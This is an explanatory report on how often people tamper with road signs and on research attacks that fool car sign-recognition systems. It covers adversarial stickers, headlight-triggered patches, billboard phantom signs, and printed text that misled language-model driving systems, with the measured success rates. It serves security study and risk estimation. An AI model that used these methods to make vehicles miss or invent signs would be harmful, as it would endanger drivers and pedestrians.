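Every year road agencies replace signs that people have stolen, shot or painted. Very little of this damage has anything to do with cars' cameras, but it shows how many people are willing to interfere with the road and why.

### How many signs do people damage?

The most careful count comes from North Carolina, where Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues rode with state inspection crews at night in early 2005 as the crews checked 1,681 signs. *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy* reports that the crews rejected 78 signs because of damage by people, mostly from paintballs, guns and eggs.

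That damage had built up since the previous inspection, so it is not yet a yearly figure. The researchers assumed that crews inspect interstates every year, other main roads every two years and secondary roads every three. Spread over those intervals, the 78 damaged signs become about 25 a year, and

25 / 1,681 = 1.5% of signs per year.

This rate is too low for tampering as a whole because it leaves out stolen signs, which were not there to inspect, and many signs with bullet holes, which crews had already replaced after the hunting season. Immaneni and colleagues estimated from the state's spending that the state replaces another 2.9% of its signs each year outside the inspections, about two-thirds of them because of damage by people. Adding those brings the rate to about 3.4%, which is probably too high because it includes signs that drivers and mowers knocked down by accident.

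Utah's figure looks the same but measures something else. Khalilikhah and Heaslip (2017), in *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, used photographs of more than 97,000 signs, taken in 2012 from a survey vehicle. About 1,500 of the signs, or 1.5%, showed vandalism. This is the share of signs in a damaged state at one moment, which depends on how quickly crews repair them:

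share damaged = yearly rate × average time before repair.

Utah's yearly rate is also 1.5% if a vandalised sign stays up for a year, but only 0.5% if it stays up for three. This count also leaves out stolen signs.

Some sources give higher figures with less evidence. InTrans' *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) reports a belief that vandals damage one in ten of Iowa's signs each year, but cites no study for it. At that rate, nearly 80% of signs would be vandalised within 15 years. Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) reports a county engineer's estimate that a quarter of all signs ever put up in the Tampa area of Florida end up vandalised, knocked down or stolen. If a sign lasts 15 years, that is about 2% a year, which is much closer to the North Carolina figure.

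Vandalism rates also differ widely between places. In Utah, 2.2% of rural signs showed vandalism, compared with 0.9% of urban ones, and signs warning of turns and curves made up 30% of the vandalised signs.

### Who does it, and why?

Most people who steal signs are young. *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (Harris, 1992) reports two surveys of students in Iowa. In 1985, a fifth of 506 students said they had belonged to a group that took a sign. In a later telephone survey of 194 college students, 22% of the men and 5% of the women said they had been involved in a theft. Students most often said they took a sign because they liked what it said and wanted it in their rooms, and about a quarter mentioned pressure from friends.

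A spokesman for Wyoming's transport department gave much the same explanation in *People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”* (McDaniel, 2024). In one part of the state, the department planned to replace 476 signs, of which 53 were vandalised or destroyed and 55 were missing (*Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety*, WYDOT, 2024). Most of the rest had peeled or faded.

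Harris also collected reports from five Iowa counties between autumn 1983 and 1987. The reports covered 3,653 incidents. Stop signs were the most frequent target, with 710, or around 40 per county per year.

| What happened to the sign | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Broken | 38% |
| Stolen | 34% |
| Shot | 11% |
| Pulled out | 6% |
| Painted | 2% |
| Bent | 1% |
| Other | 8% |

Some of the broken signs may have been accidents, because a few counties also blamed large farm machinery. Of these kinds of damage, painting most resembles an adversarial attack, because it changes how the sign looks but leaves it standing. It accounts for only one incident in fifty. Nearly all the other incidents affect human drivers at least as much as cameras.

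Sign thefts have continued. In July 2025, an Ohio sheriff reported that thieves had taken many signs, including stop signs, within five days (Darke County Sheriff's Office, *Road Sign Thefts*, 2025). In August 2026, a Nebraska sheriff arrested two men, aged 18 and 24, over road signs that would cost more than $4,000 to replace (Madison County Sheriff's Office, *Arrests made in sign theft investigation*, 2026). Neither notice mentions an intent to cause a crash.

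### The fallen stop sign near Tampa

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove without stopping into a rural junction east of Tampa where the stop sign was lying on the ground. A truck with the right of way hit their car, killing all three.

Police soon found three young housemates who had stolen about 20 signs nearby. They admitted those thefts, which one of them said were "for a rush", but always denied touching this sign. In 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter, and each received 15 years in prison. At sentencing the judge told one of them that he did not believe they had meant to kill anyone, according to The Spokesman-Review.

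In 2001, Florida's District Court of Appeal overturned the convictions and ordered new trials on the manslaughter charges, for one defendant in *Miller v. State* and another in *Cole v. State*. In *Miller*, the judges called the case "extremely close" and found that the prosecutor had unfairly influenced the jury. No direct evidence connected the defendants with the fallen sign, so the case depended on whether they had been out stealing signs the night before the crash. A friend of theirs had testified, "I believe they said the day before," but the prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". She also encouraged the jurors to judge one defendant's honesty by his eye movements. One of the three judges thought the evidence too weak for any conviction.

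Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the friend had by then taken back his testimony. Another witness had seen a truck reversing towards the sign the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he came back from lunch. The most famous American case of a deadly sign theft may therefore have been an accident. Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) still described it as vandalism, with three people in prison.

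When the lawyers at the trial asked the potential jurors whether they had ever taken a road sign, half of them raised a hand. At least 11 witnesses had noticed the fallen stop sign in the 24 hours before the crash, but none reported it.

Missing stop signs have led to fatal crashes, whether or not someone removed them deliberately. In an undated report, Radio Iowa describes a fatal crash at a rural junction where someone had pulled up the stop sign and laid it on the ground. In September 2025, two people died near Traverse City, Michigan, at a junction where the stop sign was lying in a ditch after an earlier crash had knocked it down (ClickOnDetroit's *Missing, damaged stop sign causes crash that killed 2 in Michigan* (2025)).

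National figures are poor. According to Go! Magazine, seven states that keep records attribute an average of two deaths a year to stolen or vandalised signs. The same rate across the country would be about 14 deaths a year if that average is for all seven states combined, or about 100 if it is for each state. Both estimates are small compared with the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year, and the people who stole or vandalised the signs hardly ever meant to kill anyone.

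### Signals, message signs and crosswalks

People who interfere with electronic equipment tend to want an audience, or a shorter journey.

In August 2006, two Los Angeles traffic engineers got into the city's signal control system during a labour dispute. They admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes, pleaded guilty to a felony and received two years' probation. The busiest approaches had very long red lights, which caused gridlock (Automotive Fleet, 2009). Nobody reported an accident, but the signals took four days to recover fully (Los Angeles Times, *Traffic engineers admit hacking*, 2008). The engineers caused this congestion with expert knowledge and inside access close to what security researchers assume of a worst-case attacker.

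Some drivers have interfered with signals for convenience. Emergency vehicles in many American cities carry transmitters that turn the lights green ahead of them, and ordinary motorists have bought similar devices. Unauthorised use has been a federal crime since 2005. These devices change the real signal and give cross traffic a red light, so they would not cause a car's camera to misread it.

Electronic message signs mostly attract pranksters. In January 2009 someone reprogrammed roadworks signs in Austin, Texas, to warn of zombies ahead, and others soon copied the idea. The messages have since become more political. In September 2026 a portable traffic sign in Toronto showed obscenities and abuse of the US government (Digital Signage Today, *Mobile digital sign hacked in Toronto*, 2026).

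In April 2025, pedestrians who pressed crosswalk buttons in three Californian cities heard fake voices of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk (NBC Bay Area's *Hacked Silicon Valley crosswalk buttons play messages imitating Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The hack required little skill. Caltrans had never changed the manufacturer's passwords, according to emails obtained by Hernandez in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*. Within days, crosswalks in Seattle were playing an imitation of Jeff Bezos's voice (Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025)).

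Hacked billboards are a more worrying case for driver assistance. *Egyptian highway billboard hacked to show porn* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 hackers took over a billboard that stretches across one of Egypt's biggest highways and showed pornography on it. TechSpot's *Digital billboards across the globe hacked to show porn* (2026) describes similar hacks in other countries and quotes the attackers' boast that "anyone with two brain cells" could do it. A printed picture of a stop sign on a billboard made Andy Weedman's Tesla brake to a standstill. The hackers in Egypt could have shown a stop sign on a far larger screen over a fast road, but they did not.

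### Interference aimed at driverless cars

Robotaxis have given people a new reason to interfere, because many of those people object to the cars themselves.

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. The group opposed a plan to let Waymo and Cruise expand, which state regulators were about to vote on. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the group's instructions to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty. Cruise replied that the cones had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion.

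A man in Denver has trapped Waymo's cars behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times since the company started its service there in September 2026. According to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a competing ride service. The registration suggests a commercial grudge but doesn't prove one. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police were not sure they could charge him with a crime.

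Stumpf also reports that Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week across all its cities. That is 48 million miles in 12 weeks, so this one man accounts for an attack every 1.6 million miles across the fleet. The rate in Denver alone must be many times higher. A base rate for attacks can therefore depend on a few persistent people and change abruptly when one of them starts or stops.

Other attackers damage the cars themselves. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in July. In San Francisco that month, a passenger was stuck inside a Waymo while vandals attacked it (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*), whereas a human driver could have tried to get away.

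None of this required a technical attack. The cars detected the cones correctly and stopped as a precaution. Even Jason Carr's T-shirt just had an ordinary picture of a stop sign on it.

There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a technical adversarial attack, such as a specially calculated sticker, against a car on a public road. The known examples are researchers' tests. Would-be attackers have been able to copy these since 2017, though a method that works in a laboratory may fail on a production car.

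### Does the past predict future attackers?

Anyone with a spanner can remove a stop sign in a few minutes, and the missing sign endangers every driver who doesn't know the junction. A sticker designed to fool a car's software is a less effective way to cause a crash, because it works only on some cars, and then only if the driver fails to notice. People have been able to remove stop signs for as long as the signs have existed, yet they almost never seem to have done it to kill. Stickers are a harder and less reliable method, so they are unlikely to attract many killers.

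This argument is strong, but a sample can't rule out rare attempts to kill. Suppose police had established the motive for all 710 stop-sign incidents in Iowa and found that nobody wanted a crash. The true share of incidents meant to kill could still be as high as about 0.4%. North Carolina had about 52,700 stop signs on its state roads. If people damage 1.5% of them a year, or about 800, a 0.4% share would mean about three attempted killings a year in that state. The same rate across the country would mean roughly 100 a year. That many attempts would very likely have led to a well-known conviction, so the real share is probably much lower, but small surveys of vandals could not have shown this.

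Attacks that affect only cameras are also harder to discover than thefts. If eleven people can drive past a fallen stop sign without reporting it, nobody is likely to report a sign that looks normal apart from a few stickers. Some of Utah's vandalised signs had stickers on them, and an inspector would have no reason to suspect that a sticker was meant to fool a camera. After a crash, police would probably blame the driver, as they would for any missed stop sign. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that these attacks have not happened than that murders by sign theft have not.

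An overlooked attack also lasts longer. If a crew replaces a stolen stop sign after three days, a sticker that stays on a sign for three years lasts about 365 times as long. That could happen on a secondary road in North Carolina, where the next inspection may be up to three years away. But the sticker endangers only the cars that misread the sign. If those are 1% of the traffic, it endangers less than four times as many cars as the theft, and drivers who brake for themselves reduce that ratio further. The ratio will grow as more cars stop for signs without waiting for the driver.

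The motives could change too. The San Francisco protesters and the man in Denver would have had no reason to put cones in front of an ordinary taxi, because the driver would get out and move them. A car that reacts automatically gives protesters, rivals and bored teenagers a reliable way to get a response. So far, the people doing this have wanted to stop cars or embarrass the companies that run them, and Safe Street Rebel took care to spare passengers. This suggests that people will more often try to make cars stop needlessly than to make them miss stop signs. A prankster who stops a car on a motorway could still cause a serious crash without meaning to.

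Past rates of tampering are least useful for estimating risk when one method works in many places. A thief has to steal each sign separately, but someone who knows a default password can get into every device that still uses it, as the crosswalk hackers found. A hacker who could display a stop sign on a network of roadside screens might affect thousands of cars in an evening, even if such an attack had never happened before.

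Anyone could download and print an attack pattern, but they would still have to visit each sign and reach it. In Utah, vandals had damaged 2.5% of signs mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road and only 0.12% of those above 10 feet. The high signs' locations may explain part of that gap, but needing a ladder probably puts most people off.

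## How well do deliberate attacks work on cars people can buy?

In 2017 researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a model they had trained themselves classified it as a speed-limit sign. The attack didn't involve any car's own software, and the researchers wrote that it "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars", according to Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self-driving cars* (2017).

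Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Earlier, the stickers only had to fool a classifier, which was given images already cropped to the sign. A detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene and seldom frames it exactly, which can stop a carefully calculated pattern from working.

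By 2019 other teams had designed stickers that fooled detectors too. That settled the dispute for research models, but not for cars on sale.

### Thirty tests on four cars

An attacker normally can't see inside a carmaker's software, so the usual approach is to design a sticker against a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues tested how well three published attacks meant to hide signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) transfer. They used two public detectors to make versions of each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

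Of the four cars tested, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both. That made five functions to attack, or 30 combinations with three attacks and two source models. Without stickers, every function recognised its sign in all three runs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that hid the stop sign from car C2 | Combinations that worked on the other four functions |
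|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of the average in the original papers. FTE had the best published record, including a success against one unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. Success on research models evidently did not reliably predict success on these cars.

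Each combination worked either in all three runs or in none, so the 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that an attack works on any one approach. An attacker who owned the same model as C2 could try several patterns and keep one that worked. Sticking a pattern on a sign without testing it first would probably fool very few passing cars.

Some of the failures could also have come from weak copies of the attacks. None of the three teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. But on research models, the copies performed about as well as the originals or better. The RP2 copy scored 60.5% against the original's 63.5%, the SIB copy 84.5% against 60.5%, and the FTE copy 98.7% against 98.8%.

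These results cover less than the claimed minimum of 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes the sales of five brands, but the team tested only four and listed a fifth to keep the tested brands anonymous. It also assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models. By the paper's own sales figures, the four tested brands had between about 19% and 30% of the market.

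The university's press release was more alarming than the results. UC Irvine (2025) announced that such attacks can make some vehicles miss signs and others detect signs that don't exist, leading to speeding and unintended emergency braking. On real cars, the team had tested only attacks that hide signs, and had judged success by what the car displayed.

### Why is it harder to hide a sign than to fake one?

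Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. They discovered that some cars still responded as if the sign were there. Against cars with this sign memory, an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once.

Earlier papers had mostly reported an average success rate over all the frames in an approach, which ignores this difference. Wang and colleagues proposed two new measures. They divide the approach into n stretches and call the attack's success rates in them f₁, f₂ and so on. If the car gets k chances to memorise the sign in each stretch, then

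hiding succeeds with probability f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ,

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ.

On the model it was designed for, FTE's success rates at hiding a sign in six five-metre stretches, starting nearest the sign, were 88.9%, 57.1%, 13.6%, 3.1%, 47.8% and 74.5%. The average is 47.5%, but the attack has to work in every stretch. If the car has one chance per stretch to detect the sign, multiplying the six rates gives an overall success rate of less than 0.1%, because the car almost always detects the sign 15 to 20 metres away. A fake sign with the same six rates would succeed 99.5% of the time, because the car has to detect it only once.

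Wang and colleagues applied the new measures over a range of speeds and memorisation times.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, on the model it was designed for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, on the model it was designed for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, on the model it was designed for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

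The new measures also reversed the ranking of two versions of SIB. By the old measure, the version that fakes a stop sign looked much weaker than the version that hides one. With sign memory, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1% on the original model. On the other models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. One refinement to fake signs raised the old score by about 22 percentage points, but with sign memory it raised success only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler fake already worked nearly every time.

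These figures assume that the attack's successes at different moments are independent. If successes clump together, the gap between hiding and faking is smaller. The results on real cars suggest that they do clump, since each combination either always worked or never did.

Sign memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. C1 was the only car without it, yet it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The only car fooled, C2, had sign memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory as only one potential major factor. Differences between the cars' software and the public models probably mattered at least as much.

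Results in bright light are a further reason to expect faking a sign to be easier than hiding one. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested attacks using fluorescent ink. On one detector, faking a sign worked in 98% of frames in dim light and 90% in brighter light, while hiding one fell from 92% to 31%. The test used a Tesla Model Y only to carry a dashcam. Research models read the signs, so the figures don't measure the performance of Tesla's own system.

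### Stronger attacks in 2025

Two studies from November 2025 suggest that production cars are more vulnerable than Wang and colleagues' results indicated. Researchers faked signs by day in one study and hid them at night in the other.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that software mistakes for signs but most people don't (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They drove two production cars past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, and cleared the cars' sign memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. This result comes from the cars' own systems and strongly supports the prediction that faking a sign is easy.

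People could see the pictures. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought one of them showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. A driver might well notice an odd poster without guessing that the car had read a speed limit on it.

A car that displays a 5 km/h limit also doesn't necessarily brake to 5 km/h. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where their fake stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs and earlier fakes never did. Their fake worked from about 30 metres away, while one of the earlier designs worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. Thatcham's proposal that cars ignore speed limits that don't exist in the country would block some of the fake speed limits.

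Attacks have also become better hidden. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested patches that look like part of the sign by day but confuse the camera when headlights shine on them. They drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign, each 20 times with the patch and 20 times without it.

| Car | Missed the ordinary sign | Missed the altered sign |
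|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 5% | 60% |
| Nissan e-Note | 10% | 75% |

This is one of the few attack tests that also measured how often the cars missed the same sign without the patch. The success rates of 60% for the Toyota and 75% for the Nissan include approaches on which the car might have missed the sign anyway, so the patch added about 55 and 65 percentage points. With 20 runs, the true miss rate under attack could be from about 36% to 81% for the Toyota and 51% to 91% for the Nissan, both clearly above the rates without the patch.

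The cars approached from 50 metres at 5 km/h, which took 36 seconds. If they had one independent chance a second to memorise the sign, the patch tested on the Toyota would have had to hide the sign 98.6% of the time to succeed in 60% of approaches. At 50 km/h there would be a tenth as many chances, and the same patch would succeed in 95% of approaches. Speed would matter less if the failures were clumped. Either way, slow tests, including Wang and colleagues' at 5 mph, probably underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed at higher speeds.

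The patch works only under headlights in fairly dim surroundings, so it would probably have failed in the bright afternoon sun in which Wang and colleagues ran their tests. But people may not notice it even at night, so a road inspector might leave it in place. In a survey with 50 participants, most of the altered signs scored between 1.71 and 2.29 on a five-point scale of unnaturalness, compared with 1.81 for an ordinary sign.

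The dashboard errors were much less dramatic than a missed stop sign. The Toyota kept showing the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the Nissan showed 60. A driver who relied on the display instead of reading the sign might drive too fast. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested their stop-sign attacks only on research models.

They also tested a defence that puts one polarising filter on the headlights and another on the camera. On research models, it stopped every attack on stop signs and at least 75% of those on a 65 mph sign. But it needs extra hardware on every car and would not protect against posters like those in Ma and colleagues' tests.

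### A stop sign for half a second

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a production car with an image of an ordinary stop sign rather than a calculated pattern. They inserted the sign into a McDonald's advert for 500 milliseconds and played the advert on a 42-inch television, in place of a digital billboard, on a road at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

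Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also tested an older Tesla computer and a Mobileye 630, an add-on camera system, according to the abstract of their paper, *Phantom of the ADAS*. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a phantom image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye.

Andy Weedman's Tesla had stopped for a stop sign printed on a billboard, with no attacker involved. The attack was new because the attacker controlled when the sign appeared and showed it so briefly that the driver was unlikely to see it.

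Most false stops are harmless, so the danger of an attack depends partly on its timing. The school-bus billboard stopped cars whether or not anyone was close behind. A hacker who could watch the road could wait for dense, fast traffic, when a sudden stop is most likely to cause a crash.

The cause is harder to find when a sign appears only briefly. Weedman worked out what was happening because the billboard was still there on his next drive. A driver who braked for a flashed sign would go back and find only a hamburger advert, and any complaint would look like other reports of phantom braking. A hacked billboard also leaves no sticker for the police to find, although the billboard company may have computer records of the intrusion.

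But a half-second flash can affect only cars close enough to detect the sign at that moment, whereas a printed billboard can stay up for months and affect every susceptible car that passes. An attacker could repeat the flash, but that would make it easier to notice.

Flashed signs are also easier to filter out than printed ones. A car that had to see a sign for a full second before accepting it would have ignored this one. That delay might be compatible with the European approval test, which allows for a second's clear view. But the car would miss some real signs that appear briefly between lorries, and the delay would not help with Weedman's billboard.

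Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, objected that lidar would defeat the attack because it measures distance and speed, not the picture on a screen. The researchers had not tested a car with lidar. Miller's objection is strong against their earlier projections of people onto the road, where lidar would detect nothing solid, but weaker against a billboard, which is a real flat surface like a stop sign. Waymo's cars, which have lidar, stopped for a man in a stop-sign T-shirt.

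Nassi answered that a car that ignores anything its other sensors can't confirm "will probably have some accidents". His team instead built software that checks an apparent sign's depth, light and surroundings before treating it as real. The software could also help when a car mistakes an ordinary billboard for a road sign.

Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was intended only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over. An attentive driver could cancel the stop, but the first second or two of braking would still surprise the driver behind. The tests date from 2020, and Tesla has since replaced much of the software, so a current car may respond differently.

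### Altered signs, road stickers and newer driving systems

In a test reported by Fortune (2020), the security company McAfee used electrical tape on a speed-limit sign to mislead a Tesla with a Mobileye camera. Unlike hiding or faking a sign, changing one limit into another can give the car two conflicting readings of the same sign. Wang and colleagues point out that if a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack mainly has to work close to the sign, but if the first reading stays in force, it has to work from far away.

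A Chinese team used cheap stickers on the road surface to make a Tesla change lanes, as Ben-Gurion University also notes. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a lane detector that mistook a deliberately cast shadow for a line, but the test was done in a controlled area and not on a production car.

Hiding a sign is much easier for an attacker with access to the car. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), researchers covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with red film, and the car no longer detected a stop sign. The film stays in front of the lens for the whole approach, so the car's memory of signs it detected earlier gives no protection. But an attacker who can tamper with the car could also damage its brakes.

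In some newer systems, called end-to-end, one neural network turns camera images directly into driving, without a separate step that reads signs. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested whether attack patches designed for one such network also work on another. The patches worked about as well as when the attacker knew the second network's details. However, both were research models built around the same type of image-processing network, which probably made the attack easier to transfer than it would be to an unknown car.

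Systems that use language models can also be vulnerable to written instructions. The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* (2026) describes printed signs that misled such systems in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. In a hallway, a small robot vehicle followed a sign that read "Proceed Onward" even though it had detected that it might hit something.

These results can't simply be combined with those for production cars. An end-to-end system may not store signs the way Wang and colleagues observed, so the advantage of faking signs over hiding them could be smaller or larger. Measuring it would require tests like theirs, with repeated drives using the same car and sign, with and without the attack.

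## How can natural errors and attackers be put into one estimate of risk?

Road testers and security researchers measure errors differently. Thatcham's testers drove ordinary roads and counted how often cars showed the wrong speed limit, whereas attack researchers look for a change to a sign that makes a car misread it. A car can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A combined estimate has to weigh each kind of error by how often it happens and how much harm it does.

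### Average error and worst error

The average error over the roads that cars actually meet is

average error = Σ p(x) × L(x).

Here x is a situation, such as a particular sign in a particular light, and p(x) is the share of encounters in which it occurs. L(x) is 1 if the car misreads the sign and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ means adding up over all situations. For an opponent, the formula becomes

worst-case error = Σ p(x) × max L(x + δ),

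where δ is a change to the scene and "max" means that the opponent picks the most damaging change from those allowed. To measure harm instead of errors, let L stand for the harm done.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 signs equally often. It misreads 20 of them unaltered, and some sticker of the permitted size would make it misread 300, including those 20. Its average error is 2% and its worst-case error is 30%, but neither figure includes the chance that anyone will attach such a sticker.

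Even the worst-case formula restricts the attacker, because it averages over all the signs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this standard measure gives the attacker a random starting image. A real attacker could choose one of the 300 vulnerable signs and succeed every time.

The result also depends heavily on which changes the formula allows. Most papers on defences let the attacker alter every pixel of the image, as long as the total change is small. Gilmer and colleagues object that the size of this total is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change, although hardly anyone would see it. On the road, the attacker also doesn't need to keep the change small. If the formula lets the attacker cover the sign with a bag, the worst-case error of every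 camera is 100%.

### The bag over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash would have little reason to put a subtle sticker on a road sign. Designing the sticker takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to its input, and found no convincing example.

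Self-driving cars also face similar problems that nobody planned. Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and shops sell shirts with road signs printed on them. A car must handle these situations safely, so reading every real sign correctly is not enough. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of software that resists tiny changes better but reads ordinary signs worse. Six years later, Jason Carr used a shirt with a road sign printed on it to stop Waymo's cars.

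The argument is strongest for hidden signs. A car that slows down when it can't find an expected stop sign has some protection against ivy, theft and stickers. In driver assistance, the human driver provides much of that protection, but a bag over the sign hides it from the driver too. This gives someone who wants a crash one more reason to prefer a bag to a sticker, while someone who wants to affect only automated cars, such as a protester or a business rival, has a reason to prefer the sticker.

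An attacker can choose the place, time and direction of an error. Natural misreadings of speed limits, such as those caused by ivy on a sign, are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but an attacker can make every one too high.

An attack that works once can also work elsewhere. Schneier (2023) argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that attacks on machine learning could scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Natural errors also repeat, since every car with the same software may brake for the same billboard, but an attacker can cause the error in new places by printing more stickers.

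Attackers can also respond to a fix. Restaurants weren't trying to fool Tesla's cars with a fast-food sign, so they didn't redesign it when Tesla taught the cars to ignore it. Security researchers, however, do look for ways around new defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences just accepted by a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven.

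Gilmer and colleagues add that the order of moves matters. If attackers must commit to a method first, the carmaker can collect examples and train the software on them, but if the carmaker moves first, attackers can design around the defence. Cars on sale fall between these two cases, because makers can update them, but only after someone notices the attack.

A fix that removes nine-tenths of natural misreadings may do nothing to stop an attacker, even if it also blocks nine of the attacker's ten patterns, because the attacker can use the tenth. To find out which pattern still works, though, the attacker needs a car to test them on.

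### Do real attackers calculate?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about machine learning in general in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many research attacks rely on gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to push a model towards a wrong answer. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so companies have not made defences against gradient-based attacks a priority.

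Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by adversarial examples, though the database does list the Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector, which had been uncertain about 9,000 or so pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers looked more closely at some of the others, they found tricks that people have known for decades.

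They attribute this to cost, since an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers have rarely measured what attacks cost. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

The title of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" claims more than the evidence supports. The team concludes in its own slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Successful attacks on cars might also go unnoticed.

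Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This is easy when a computer can run the trials. It is harder with a car, because every trial means showing the camera a new pattern, although an owner might manage that with a parked car and a screen.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* draws on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It concludes that the six most-studied kinds of attack could all apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they can usually get.

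Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Hardening a model against attack usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. If an error caused by an attack costs no more than any other, hardening breaks even at

z = p × A,

where A is the model's accuracy, p is the share of its inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost. A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points. If an attack does k times the harm of an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

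z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

With one attack per million inputs and k = 10,000, the acceptable loss is again about 0.94 points. Very rare attacks can therefore justify as much protection as common ones if they do enough damage.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to harden their models against attack, but they make exceptions, and carmakers resemble two of them. Attackers can buy a car and take it apart, and a supplier's model can end up in many other companies' products.

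### What errors under random noise reveal

A classifier's average-case and worst-case errors are connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if an image classifier sometimes fails under random noise, we should also expect errors very close to ordinary images.

Take an image that the software reads correctly and add random noise of size σ to every pixel value. The software now misreads a share μ of the noisy versions. Think of each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The nearest error is then at a distance of

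d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

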